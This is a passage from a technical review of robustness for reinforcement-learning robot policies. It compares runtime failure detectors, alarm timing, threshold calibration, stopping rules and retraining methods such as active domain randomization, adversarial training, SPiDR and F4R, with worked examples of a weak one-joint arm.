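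A detector can safely miss a change that has no effect, so the gap between variance and error is the more serious problem. The critics receive only a state and an action, so their variance is identical for a strong arm and a weak arm that pass through the same angle at the same speed under the same command. Weak motors can raise the variance only by leading to unusual states or commands, and recordings of a cautious default policy may contain few of these.

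The paper's appendix acknowledges that low variance does not prove the target is familiar, and that all the critics could converge on the same biased estimate. High variance is therefore a good reason to hold a policy back, but low variance alone is a weak reason to release it. UARL also randomizes one parameter at a time, so it might approve the ErgoReacher arm without ever training on an arm that is weak in every joint. (As and colleagues use disagreement differently in SPiDR, as a penalty during training.)

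### Comparing predictions with what happens next

A learned dynamics model gives a more direct test because it uses the next state. It learns from normal runs to predict the next state from the current state and action. In deployment, the monitor compares these predictions with the states the robot reaches, and large errors suggest that the dynamics have changed.

Suppose the one-joint arm is level and receives a full upward command. At every gain in the training range, the motor delivers 0.5 newton-metres, so a model would predict that the link's velocity changes by 0.17 radians per second upward in a 20-millisecond step. At 0.2 times the default gain, it instead changes by 0.12 radians per second downward, so the prediction is off by about 0.3 radians per second after a single step.

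The change is much harder to detect if the policy commands only 0.11 radians. The torque is then between 0.066 and 0.44 newton-metres across the training range, and 0.044 on the weak arm. After one step, the weak arm's speed differs from that of the weakest training arm by only 0.07 radians a second. A model trained on randomized gains must cover the whole range, so the weak arm looks almost normal until the policy gives a large command. By then the arm may be too low to recover. A brief full command from a safe posture at the start of a shift would reveal the weakness earlier.

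Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors in *OOD-RL-Bench*, using one agent trained to land the simulated lunar lander. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal episodes, then tested them on nine types of fault, each introduced at step 166 in 20 episodes of up to 500 steps. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a step with the fault gets a higher score than a normal one, so guessing gives 50%.

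| Detector | What raises the score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | Errors in predicting the next state | 87.4% |
| Time-series features | Unusual patterns over a short window | 83.9% |
| Density estimate | States that are rare in normal runs | 73.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread among several models' predictions | 72.0% |
| Autoencoder | Errors in reconstructing its input | 70.5% |
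| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the normal average | 64.9% |
| Lyapunov divergence | Nearby trajectories moving apart | 53.9% |
| Cumulative sum | A small deviation that persists | 49.5% |

Prediction error was the best detector of the three changes in dynamics. It scored 92.7% when the fault scaled every movement and 86.9% when the scaling built up over 200 steps, but only 63.6% when the scaling applied just while the main engine fired. The last fault is most like a weak motor, which has no effect until the motor runs.

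The score is low partly because Mittag and colleagues label every step after the onset as faulty, including those with the main engine off. If the engine fired in 27% of the steps, a detector that was perfect with the engine on and guessed with it off would score 64%. The ranking also comes from one agent in one game. None of these scores measures danger, because a harmless improvement in the engine would look unfamiliar too.

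*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that prediction errors tend to rise late in an episode or when the robot touches something, even if nothing is wrong. Comparing late steps with early ones can therefore make a useless detector look good. Mittag and colleagues instead compare each faulty step with the same step of a normal episode. With this correction, the Lyapunov detector, which had looked strong, performed only slightly better than chance.

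Detectors can be simple. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only an episode's average and its similarity to a summary of the training data. Its reported accuracy is about 5 percentage points higher than that of strong competitors, with about 1/600 of the computation. Because it averages over a whole episode, it is better suited to checks between episodes than to alarms during one.

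In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) tested a monitor on 21 simulated cheetahs trained by reinforcement learning. The monitor measures how well observations and actions predict what comes next, and raises an alarm if any of four related quantities moves more than three standard deviations from its normal value. It detected 89.3% of disturbances with a median delay of 42 measurement windows, while a monitor that tracked reward detected 44.0% with a median delay of 184.

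Tracking four quantities also makes false alarms more likely. If the quantities were independent and normally distributed, at least one would cross its limit within 42 windows in more than a third of undisturbed runs. The true figure is probably lower because successive windows are similar. Even so, a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate at the same limits.

### A warning in mid-air

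In an early study, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), Kenton, Filos and colleagues trained agents in a limited number of environments and counted catastrophes in new ones. Their results show that a good prediction can come too late. The environments differed only in their starting layout, so the study provides little direct evidence about new dynamics.

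The first task was a 5-by-5 grid with one goal and one lava cell. Entering the lava counted as a catastrophe, while running out of time was an acceptable failure. In the harder version, the agent saw only the 3-by-3 area around it. A standard agent still entered the lava in some new grids after training on 1,000 others.

Averaging nine independently trained networks reduced these catastrophes, and so did a blocking classifier. The classifier learned from the training records which actions led straight into lava, and it checked the agent's preferred action before each move. If the predicted danger was too high, it checked the agent's next choice, and the episode ended if no action passed. With more than 100 training grids, agents with the classifier solved fewer new grids than those without it, possibly because the classifier was too cautious.

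The second task was a simplified version of CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents on each of several sets of 10 to 200 levels, but combining the five did little to reduce catastrophes. In the grid, the fatal action comes immediately before the lava, but in CoinRun it is the take-off, several steps before the agent lands. Once in the air, the agent can't avoid the lava.

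The researchers then tried to predict catastrophes from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the five agents' value estimates:

U = αμ + βσ

Kenton and colleagues tested on 1,000 new levels whether U, with various weights α and β, could predict that the agent would hit lava within the next 1 or 10 steps. Including the disagreement signal σ improved one-step predictions for agents trained on 10 levels. It helped less over 10 steps, and less for agents trained on more levels. Kenton and colleagues suggest using such predictions to request human help, but one step before the lava the agent is usually already in the air, and help would come too late to save it.

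### When an alarm comes in time

An alarm can prevent a failure only if a safe fallback exists and takes over while it can still succeed:

detector delay + reaction time < time to the point of no return

All three times are measured from the moment trouble begins. The detector delay ends with the alarm, and the reaction time ends when the fallback takes effect. The point of no return here depends on the fallback. It may come well before the last recoverable state, since another controller might still succeed after the fallback no longer can.

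For example, suppose the one-joint arm is at rest 30 degrees from upright, above a table that would stop it at the horizontal. Its gain is 0.2 times the default, and the policy keeps commanding 0.11 radians, so the arm begins to fall. The fallback, a full upward command, works on a stationary arm up to 65 degrees from upright, but a falling arm travels further before it stops. Ignoring friction, the fallback has to take effect before the arm reaches 38 degrees, about 100 milliseconds after it starts to fall.

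| | Alarm after one high reading | Alarm after three high readings |
|---|---|---|
| Detector delay, at one reading every 20 ms | 20 ms | 60 ms |
| Reaction time | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Fallback takes effect | 70 ms | 110 ms |
| Angle of the arm by then | 34° | 40° |
| Outcome | The arm recovers | The arm falls and stays down |

Waiting for two more readings turns a recovery into a failure. Even the faster alarm works only if the first reading looks abnormal, which is doubtful because the weak arm responds to such a small command almost as the training arms do. A human operator who needs half a second to react could not help. A brake that can hold the link at any angle would move the point of no return much later, so a better fallback can help more than a faster detector.

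*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed around a specific fallback, a balancing policy apparently trained by reinforcement learning. The monitor estimates whether this policy could bring a Unitree G1 humanoid back to a stationary standing posture within three seconds. If this looks doubtful, or if the state is too unlike the monitor's training data, the balancing policy takes over.

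To train the monitor, the researchers repeatedly ran the balancing policy from different states and recorded how close it came to standing still. A second program pushed the simulated robot into unfamiliar states that might still be recoverable, which provided new starting points. They then tested the monitor on a walking robot, with 4,096 simulated trials per condition:

| Walking policy | Longest push | Falls without the monitor | Falls with the monitor | Trials with an intervention |
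|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Normal | 0.30 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Degraded by sensor noise and blackouts | None | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Degraded by sensor noise and blackouts | 0.30 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

With the normal policy, the monitor predicted every fall. But under the longest pushes, the interventions prevented only about 27% of the falls, so many alarms came too late for this fallback or in situations it could not handle. About 40% of the interventions came in trials where the robot would have stayed up anyway.

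Feng and colleagues report an average of 0.58 seconds between a confident prediction of failure and the robot's torso hitting the ground. That may be long enough to soften a fall, but the robot becomes unable to recover before it hits the ground, so it has less time, if any, to prevent the fall.

They expect fewer falls on the real robot, provided its dynamics are well within the randomized range. Outside that range, the monitor could be wrong without warning. Its inputs describe the robot's posture and motion but not its motor strength, so a robot with very weak motors could be in a state that looks familiar and recoverable but is neither.

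### Setting the alarm threshold

*Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines two measures for a runtime monitor. The false-positive rate is the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm, and the mean detection time is the average time to an alarm in failed runs. The mean detection time excludes failures that the monitor missed, so a monitor that catches only the one failure in ten that is obvious from the start would look very fast. The tester therefore also has to report the share of missed failures.

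Testers often have few recorded failures, so many methods set the threshold from successful runs alone. Conformal prediction, a method for turning past scores into a limit with a known error rate, works as follows in its simplest form:

1. Record n successful runs under normal conditions, separate from those used to build the monitor.
2. Note the monitor's highest score in each run, and sort these n scores from lowest to highest.
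3. Choose the largest acceptable false-alarm rate, α.
4. Calculate (n + 1)(1 − α), round it up, and use the score at that position as the threshold.

With α at 5% and 59 runs, the threshold is the 57th-lowest score. With 19 runs it is the highest score, and with fewer than 19 the method can't guarantee 5%.

Using the highest score of each run matters because the monitor has many chances to raise a false alarm during a run. If the score at each normal step had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, 99% of 500-step runs would include a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) presents another solution for monitors that check a learned safety condition. The monitor accumulates evidence that the condition is false, and while the condition holds, the chance of any alarm during the whole episode is at most α.

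The conformal guarantee requires that new runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) notes that this holds only approximately when a robot attempts tasks that were not in the calibration data. Unfamiliar dynamics also violate this requirement. More importantly, the guarantee covers only false alarms and doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses, because the calibration uses no failed runs.

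Designers have several ways to reduce false alarms, each with a price:

- **A threshold that changes over time.** Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Back on Track*, start with a high threshold and lower it over roughly three seconds, because their score is high at the start even in successful runs. The monitor is therefore less sensitive to early failures.
- **Several high readings in a row.** *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes an alarm that goes off only after the score has stayed above the threshold for several consecutive frames. This filters out noise but adds delay.
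- **Agreement between detectors.** Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raise an alarm only if the observations look unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also unusually uncertain, since a policy can handle many unfamiliar situations.

Suppose two independent detectors each have a 10% false-alarm rate and miss 10% of failures. Acting only when both raise an alarm lowers the false-alarm rate to 1% but raises the share of missed failures to 19%. Acting when either raises an alarm gives a 19% false-alarm rate and misses only 1% of failures. This is often the better rule for a robot that can pause safely, because a needless pause does much less harm than a missed catastrophe.

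Many recent results come from policies trained by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement-learning agents. Römer and colleagues tested such imitation-trained policies in five simulated and real environments, where their monitor had the highest accuracy and the shortest detection time of the methods they compared. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents Sentinel, a monitor for imitation-trained policies that checks for inconsistent behaviour and a lack of progress on the task, without needing recorded failures.

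Crosby and colleagues also monitored imitation-trained policies, but added a fallback that plans a short correction and then returns control to the original policy. The success rate rose from 72.6% to 81.5% on ten simulated tasks and from 40% to 60% on a real arm. Each planning cycle took 108 milliseconds on the real arm. An arm that has reached for the wrong object can usually wait that long, but the falling arm in the example above would already be unable to recover. In the simulated tests, the researchers varied the starting positions of the arm and the objects, not the dynamics, and the monitor had trained on runs with the same variations.

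### What a stopping rule can guarantee

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) also study imitation learning in *Learning When to Stop*, a theoretical paper on when a policy should stop if the dynamics may have changed in any way. The learner gets full expert demonstrations from the training environment, but from the target environment it sees only the states the expert visited, not the actions. If the expert visits completely different states in the two environments, even unlimited training data can't show which actions are right in the target, so the policy needs the option to stop.

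A good stopping rule has to meet two conditions:

- **Completeness:** in the training environment, the policy stops early in at most a small share ε of episodes.
- **Soundness:** in the target environment, the policy's expected cost up to the moment it stops exceeds the expert's over the same period by at most ε.

A policy that always stops at once is sound but useless, and one that never stops is complete but may be unsafe. For policies that always choose the same action in the same state, the method, SeqRejectron, works in four steps:

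1. Keep every candidate policy that matches all the training demonstrations.
2. Pick one of them to run.
3. Use the target recordings to choose a small set of the other candidates as validators. Whichever candidate turns out to be the expert, the validators should rarely object later than the expert's first disagreement with the running policy.
4. Run the chosen policy until any validator would take a different action, then stop.

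UARL and SeqRejectron both treat disagreement as a warning. In SeqRejectron, Goel and colleagues select validators that cover the possible mistakes on the target recordings, whereas UARL's critics may all make the same mistake.

Suppose there are N candidate policies and n demonstrations from each environment. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of early stops in training and the extra cost in the target, as a fraction of the largest possible cost, are both at most:

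6 × √(6k ln N / n), where k is log₂(5/δ) rounded up

This bound doesn't depend on episode length, but it still requires a lot of data. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, k is 7, and lowering the bound to 10% takes about 2.1 million demonstrations from each environment. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies. The theory shows that a stopping rule can have a guarantee under arbitrary new dynamics, but these bounds are too loose to certify a robot from ten recordings.

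The method also needs an expert that can already operate in the target environment, and such an expert may not exist for an arm with failing motors. The cost calculation ends when the policy stops, which is reasonable for a fixed arm that can hold its position. But if a humanoid stops mid-stride, it falls afterwards, and the bound leaves out the cost of the fall.

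## Retraining on the failures found and testing again

A monitor may stop a robot before it fails, but the policy stays the same and will start to fail again when the conditions return. To prevent this, the designer can retrain the policy or limit where the robot works. The failures found in testing are useful for both, but they can't then serve as evidence that the repair worked.

| Option | Reason to choose it | Main drawback |
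|---|---|---|
| Train more often on hard conditions | It changes only how training draws ξ, so it works with most training algorithms | The policy may get worse in easy conditions |
| Optimize the worst cases | Rare failures count even if the average is good | Training can collapse or make the policy too cautious |
| Penalize uncertain regions | It needs no examples of failure | It doesn't help where all the simulators agree and are wrong |
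| Reconstruct observed failures | It can include effects that nobody thought to randomize | A real failure has to happen first, and the diagnosis has to be right |
| Narrow the operating range | It takes effect at once, and it is the only remedy for unsolvable conditions | The robot does less work, and someone has to measure the condition |

These options combine well. An operating limit can protect the robot while the designer retrains the policy.

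If the failure lies outside the training range, the designer usually has to widen the range as well. As with the one-joint arm, more training within the old range may never expose the policy to what happens beyond it.

### Training where behaviour differs most

Active domain randomization, the method that Mehta and colleagues compared with uniform sampling on the ErgoReacher arm, learns which conditions to train on. (OpenAI's automatic domain randomization has the same initials but is a different method, which widens the ranges as the policy improves.) It needs a reference simulator with default parameters, and it runs in a loop:

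1. Ten or fifteen small neural networks, the samplers, each propose a set of parameters ξ within the training ranges.
2. The current policy runs for one episode in a simulator with each proposed ξ, and for one episode in the reference simulator.
3. Another network, the discriminator, looks at single steps from the randomized runs. Each step consists of a state, an action and the next state. The network estimates the probability that the step came from a randomized simulator, and the method averages these estimates over the run.
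4. Each sampler earns the logarithm of this probability as its reward. The reward is close to 0 if the discriminator is almost certain and −0.69 if it can only guess.
5. The policy trains on the randomized runs, with the task's usual reward.
6. The samplers adjust their proposals to earn more. Their training algorithm, Stein variational policy gradient, also pushes them apart so that they don't all propose the same conditions.
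7. The discriminator trains on the new runs.

The policy therefore trains most in conditions where its behavior differs from its behavior in the reference simulator. Mehta and colleagues expect this difference to shrink as the policy masters a condition, causing the samplers to choose other conditions.

But a difference in behaviour isn't necessarily a failure. Because each step includes the next state, the discriminator could recognize a strong motor by how quickly a link speeds up, even if the policy handles it perfectly. The method also can't tell a difficult condition from an impossible one, which is why it produced degenerate policies when the lunar lander's engine could be too weak to land.

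Training stops after a million steps in randomized simulators, not counting the reference episodes, which don't train the policy. If both kinds of episode are similar in length, the method simulates about twice as many steps as uniform randomization.

### The lander, the puck and the arm

The samplers' effects are clearest in the lunar lander task. Uniform randomization over engine strengths from 8 to 20 produced policies that failed with weak engines. A policy trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did well across the whole range, so training on hard conditions carried over to easy ones. Active domain randomization came close to this result without prior information about which strengths were hard.

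For the first 650,000 steps, the samplers chose engine strengths almost evenly. They then concentrated on strong engines, which the policy had not yet mastered. By 800,000 steps the policy could land with all the strong engines, and the samplers moved to weak engines only after that. A designer who had fixed the list of hard conditions at the start would have missed the temporary problem with strong engines.

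In the Pusher task, a simulated arm with three joints has to push a puck to a target. At the default friction and damping, the puck stops as soon as the arm stops pushing, but at lower values it keeps sliding. Mehta and colleagues trained with both parameters between 0.67 and 1 times the default, and tested extrapolation between 0.5 and 0.67. The puck slid in only a quarter of the training conditions, and the samplers chose the hardest of these most often. The resulting policies left the puck closer to the target in all but one of the test regions, and their performance varied less.

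With uniform sampling, the Pusher policy first improved on the hardest test condition and then got worse, an example of catastrophic forgetting. With active domain randomization, the policy also got worse at times, but only slightly, and it recovered quickly. Mehta and colleagues attribute the high variance under uniform sampling on ErgoReacher to the random mix of easy and hard episodes, which makes the policy alternately learn good and bad behavior. The quality of the final policy then depends partly on when training stops.

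Active domain randomization could also reach the combinations of weak joints that uniform draws almost never produce. The method rescales each parameter's range to run from 0 to 1, and each sampler moves through these ranges in steps of up to 0.05. If this limit applies to each parameter separately, a sampler can reach the combination where every joint is weakest within 20 steps from any starting point. The paper shows which conditions the samplers produced for the lander and the puck but not for the arm, so we don't know whether they reached that combination.

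Besides the reaching trials on the real arm, the researchers ran a pushing task with a slippery or rough puck, again with five policies per method and 25 random goals each. Similarly, active domain randomization did as well as uniform sampling or better, with less spread in its results.

These experiments show better average performance and more consistent results, but none of them counted irreversible failures, so they do not show that fewer arms fall and stay down.

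The trained samplers can be reused. Mehta and colleagues used them to train a new lander policy from scratch, and it generalized even better than the original, though it learned the default task more slowly. A designer who has to retrain after every round of tests could save time this way, as long as the same conditions are hard for the new policy.

### Training on the worst tenth

Training can also select episodes by their reward rather than by unusual behaviour. *EPOpt* (2016) introduced a method that trains on only the worst episodes. In each round of the version that Packer and colleagues tested, the policy runs 100 episodes, each with newly drawn physics, and the method updates the policy on the ten with the lowest reward. For the first 100 rounds, it uses every episode so that the policy can learn the basics.

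In the earlier example, policy A (100 in 95% of worlds, 0 in the rest) has a better average than policy B (90 everywhere). But in the worst tenth of worlds, A averages 50 and B still averages 90, so training on the worst tenth favours B.

Training on only the worst tenth of episodes has a limited effect on rarer failures, because it can raise a failure's share of the training data by a factor of ten at most. For example, 0.4% of uniform draws produce an ErgoReacher arm with all eight parameters in the lower half of their ranges. If such arms always land in the worst tenth, they make up 3.9% of the episodes used for training. The method does nothing for failures that never appear in the draws.

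Packer and colleagues added the method to two training algorithms, PPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic), each with and without a network that has memory. The table gives average success rates over their six tasks, first without and then with worst-case training:

| Algorithm and network | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no memory | 70.6% → 85.2% | 48.4% → 59.3% |
| PPO, memory | 41.0% → 15.4% | 21.6% → 10.0% |
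| A2C, no memory | 76.6% → 7.7% | 63.7% → 2.4% |
| A2C, memory | 72.2% → 20.9% | 60.8% → 5.4% |

Worst-case training helped in only one of the four cases, and even in that case plain A2C without memory extrapolated better (63.7% against 59.3%). When combined with A2C, worst-case training mostly failed to produce a working policy even for the default physics.

A2C may have collapsed because it made too few updates. Training lasted 15,000 episodes, split into 150 rounds of 100. PPO typically updates the network many times on each batch of data, whereas A2C typically updates it once and relies on many small batches. Discarding the good episodes can't be the whole explanation, since the method discarded none in the first 100 rounds.

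With PPO, worst-case training improved results on Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper, where the policy chooses a force on a continuous scale, and worsened them on the other three tasks. Packer and colleagues conclude that continuous actions are important for the method. But the three tasks that improved also have rewards that change gradually, so the study can't separate the effect of the actions from that of the rewards. In MountainCar, one of the tasks that got worse, the policy loses one point at every step until the car reaches the hilltop, so every episode in which it never gets there has the same score. If the worst ten episodes all score −200, the policy can't learn from them which actions were better.

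### One adversary or several

An adversary searches for the worst case by learning to make the policy fail. Vinitsky and colleagues studied adversaries that add a disturbance to the policy's commands at every step and receive the negative of the policy's reward.

A policy can overfit to a single adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind from the north. The robot learns to lean into that wind and may fall over when it stops or comes from the south. To prevent this, they train several adversaries at once and pick one at random for each episode, so the robot has to be ready for any of them.

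In a swap test, policies trained against one adversary scored well against it but very badly against adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained against three held up against all of them. The researchers then tested the policies on eight held-out combinations of friction for each robot. The average rewards over ten training seeds were:

| Training | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
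| Default physics, no adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomization | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Training against several adversaries worked clearly better than training against one on Hopper, but made almost no difference on Ant. Results on Hopper peaked at about three adversaries, perhaps because each adversary gets less training when there are many.

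In experiments by Vinitsky and colleagues, a half-cheetah policy trained with domain randomization performed much worse than one trained without it. The randomized policy did well at low friction at the expense of performance across the rest of the range. The problem disappeared when they changed the training range for friction from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5 times the default. A designer who adds extreme conditions to training after a failed test should therefore retest the ordinary ones.

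What a policy can learn from training against an adversary depends on the disturbances the adversary can produce. In these experiments, the policy's commands ranged from −1 to 1, and the adversary could add at most 0.25 in either direction. It could therefore reduce a full command by at most a quarter, which is too little to reproduce the effect of a motor at half strength.

An adversary can be a search procedure instead of a neural network. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a three-fingered robot hand to turn a valve with some of its joints locked. After each block of training, a search locked one joint at a time to find which one reduced the policy's performance most. It kept that joint locked and repeated the process to find the worst second joint. Training continued with both joints locked, and then the search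 ran again.

For a hand with nine joints, the search takes 17 tests instead of the 36 needed to try every pair, and the difference grows with the number of joints. However, the search can miss two joints that matter little separately but are crucial together.

On the real hand, the retrained policy coped with most pairs of locked joints, each tested in ten trials. With random noise added to its commands, it succeeded in 23 of 30 trials, compared with 3 of 30 for a standard policy. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because in one experiment the standard policy could not turn the real valve even with every joint working. Yang and colleagues also told the policy which joints had locked, and report that training didn't converge without this information, so a robot would need to diagnose its own faults reliably to benefit.

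### Making uncertain behaviour expensive

SPiDR takes a different approach and makes the policy pay for going where the simulators disagree. It is meant to close the gap exposed by the three-state counterexample, in which a policy meets its safety budget in simulation but exceeds it in reality. As and colleagues start from a bound on the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average distance between simulated and real next states

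The distance compares where an action leads in a simulator with where it leads in reality. If the outcomes are random, it is the smallest average shift that would turn the simulated outcomes into the real ones (the Wasserstein distance). This distance is then averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. L is the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states.

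Small errors add up because they can recur at every step. When γ is 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so if L is 1, an average error of 0.01 per step can add almost 1 to the total cost. The bound is exact in the three-state counterexample, where adding 4.95 to the unsafe action's simulated cost of 54.45 gives its real cost of 59.40. A designer who knew the true distance could therefore have ruled that action out.

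Nobody knows the true distance without data from the robot, so SPiDR uses disagreement among simulators as a substitute. Its training procedure is:

1. Draw a set of parameters ξ for each training simulator, and n further sets for comparison.
2. At each step, let the policy choose an action and carry it out in the training simulator.
3. Carry out the same action from the same state in the n comparison simulators.
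4. Calculate v, the variance of the n predicted next states, summed over all the components of the state (every angle, speed and so on).
5. Record the cost of the step as c + λv, where c is the ordinary cost and λ sets the strength of the penalty.
6. Train the policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average total of these higher costs within the budget.

In three simulated tasks, eight comparison simulators were enough to keep the policy within budget, and using 32 slowed training only slightly. In a simulated cart-pole, disagreement was highest near upright, where a small push determines which way the pole falls. The penalty therefore encourages the policy to avoid delicate situations or pass through them gently.

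### Five trials with a car and ten with a quadruped

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on the two real machines on which ordinary domain randomization had exceeded its safety limit.

The remote-controlled car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving the arena, and faster collisions counted more toward the safety limit. In five trials per policy, SPiDR stayed within that limit. It also earned more reward than the policy trained with ordinary domain randomization, which often overshot the goal because it drove faster.

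The other machine was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that followed commands to walk and turn. Each time step added 1 to the cost if any joint came too close to the end of its range, where the legs can collide. In ten trials per policy, the robot trained with SPiDR again stayed within the budget, followed commands about as well as with ordinary domain randomization, and never fell. With RAMU, an existing method for safe training, it followed commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, but RAMU's training did not vary the physics.

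Ten trials of one policy without a fall give a 95% upper confidence bound of 26% on its failure rate. The quadruped's budget also applied to joint positions, so meeting it is only indirect evidence about falls.

Two simpler remedies did not work for the car. In simulation, As and colleagues widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy still broke the limit in a more realistic simulator. On the real car, they tried policies trained with a smaller budget. These came closer to the limit, but even a policy trained with a budget of zero exceeded it, partly because the training algorithm could not find a policy that met such a strict budget. A smaller budget also restricts the policy equally everywhere, while SPiDR restricts it most where the simulators disagree.

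The strength of the penalty, λ, is hard to set from simulation alone. As and colleagues recommend starting on the real robot with a large value and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget. If the initial value is large enough, the first run is safe and the later ones only improve performance. But the designer has to judge what is large enough, and real trials used to choose λ can't also serve as an independent test of the chosen policy.

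### What the guarantee assumes

A proof by As and colleagues shows that a policy trained with a large enough penalty stays within its budget in reality. The proof requires that some policy can satisfy the stricter budget, and it also rests on assumptions that unseen dynamics can easily violate.

A finite L exists only if future cost does not jump between neighbouring states, but it does jump at a point of no return. For example, with its gain at 0.2 times the default, the one-joint arm can rise from rest at 64 degrees but falls from 66 degrees even under a full upward command. Random disturbances would smooth out the jump, but L and the penalty needed would still be very large.

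To justify using disagreement, the paper further assumes that reality is close to the average of the simulators. Under its measure of closeness, this rules out any outcome that none of the simulators could produce. The paper also assumes that the predicted next states always differ by some minimum amount. The one-joint arm breaks both assumptions if only its gain varies. When the arm is level and receives a full upward command, every gain in the training range produces the same upward movement, so the simulators agree and the penalty is zero. The weak arm moves downward, which no training simulator predicts.

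SPiDR therefore protects best against effects that already appear in part in the training simulators. To cover a failure like the one-joint arm's, the designer would have to include comparison simulators with lower gains, so that at least some of them predict the fall.

The guarantee also applies to the average total cost. If a crash costs 50 and the budget is 1, a policy that crashes in 2% of episodes and has no other costs is within budget. If a failure must almost never happen, the designer needs a very small budget or a separate test of the failure rate.

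### Rebuilding failures from the real robot

Real failures reveal problems that the designer never thought to simulate. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *F4R*, turn recordings of them into training environments for a robot arm that handles objects on a table. The arm's policy is a vision-language-action model that first learned from human demonstrations. Each round of repair has six steps:

1. Run the policy on the real robot and record its failures.
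2. Have a vision-language model study the video and identify the earliest mistake and its likely cause.
3. Rebuild the scene in a simulator, with the objects and the conditions linked to the failure.
4. Run the old policy in the rebuilt scene. If it succeeds more than 70% of the time, repeat the diagnosis and the reconstruction. After three rejections, use broad randomization instead.
5. Vary the conditions linked to the failure and keep the others fixed or nearly so. Train the policy on successful simulated demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning, with the original real data mixed in to prevent forgetting.
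6. Return the policy to the robot and collect new failures.

Yu and colleagues tested four tasks with 20 real trials each, both in familiar conditions and in conditions that had caused failures:

| Training | Familiar conditions | Failure conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 62.5% | 26.3% |
| An hour of new human demonstrations | 91.3% | 71.3% |
| Simulation with broad randomization | 87.5% | 77.5% |
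| F4R | 93.8% | 90.0% |

The two simulation methods differed only in where they trained, so the gap in the last column, 72 successes in 80 trials compared with 62, is good evidence for concentrating training on diagnosed failures. Most of the improvement came from the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning alone raised success in the failure conditions only from 26.3% to 32.5%, because the policy hardly ever succeeded by chance and so had little to learn from. Demonstrations alone raised it to 83.8%.

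The same could happen to a policy learning to lift a fallen arm. If it almost never succeeds during training, more episodes with the arm on the floor won't help much, and the designer may need to start the arm in easier postures or train the policy on a demonstration of a successful recovery.

Step 4 is worth copying, since a reconstruction in which the old policy succeeds has probably left out the cause of the failure. But the 70% limit is lenient. In the real failure conditions, the old policy succeeded in at most 40% of trials on any task, so a much easier scene could pass. A stricter check would require a similar failure rate and the same kind of failure. The diagnosis also needs checking, because the model got the stage or the cause wrong in 11 of 80 recordings on its first attempt.

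Most of the failures came from unfamiliar layouts, lighting or clutter, which show up on camera. Friction and motor strength are harder to estimate from video. Measurements can also be misleading, as Dai and colleagues found on their slippery floor. If the simulated physics is wrong, a retrained policy could pass every simulated test and still slip on the real floor.

### A failure used for training can't test the repair

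A condition is no longer held out once it has influenced the policy. The designer therefore needs to test on new conditions to find out whether retraining has made the robot safer in general or only in the cases it practised.

Suppose a policy fails in 1,000 of 10,000 equally likely conditions. A tester draws 100 conditions at random and finds ten failures. Retraining on these ten fixes them and 190 similar failures that the tester had not found, and causes no new ones.

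| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 10% | 8% |
| Failures in the original 100 conditions | 10 | 0 |
| Expected failures in 100 fresh conditions | 10 | 8 |

On the original conditions, the policy appears to have gone from ten failures to none. A tester who treated this as an ordinary clean run would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 3%, although the true rate is 8%. At that rate, a fresh set of 100 conditions would have about a one in 4,000 chance of producing no failures.

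The same caution applies to F4R's results. The method trained around failures from the robot's deployment, and the tests in the last column of the table used the same kind of conditions. The 90% success rate shows that the repair worked for those known problems, but it doesn't measure how often the robot will meet new ones.

A test used to choose the best version of a policy is no longer a reliable check on that version, even if the policy never trained on the test conditions. A policy with a failure rate of just over 1% has a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If a designer tests 20 such policies and their results are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes is 64%.

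Vinitsky and colleagues avoided this by splitting their conditions. They used one set of altered masses and frictions to choose the settings of their training algorithms, and kept the eight friction combinations for the final comparison. For a policy that goes through several repairs, a tester can keep three sets:

- **A repair set** contains every known failure. Training may use it freely, and each new version should pass it, but a pass says nothing about the overall failure rate.
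- **A selection set** serves to compare versions and choose settings. It should include ordinary conditions, because a repair can damage skills that the policy already had.
- **A final set** comes from the stated deployment distribution. The tester uses it once, on the version that the operator intends to deploy.

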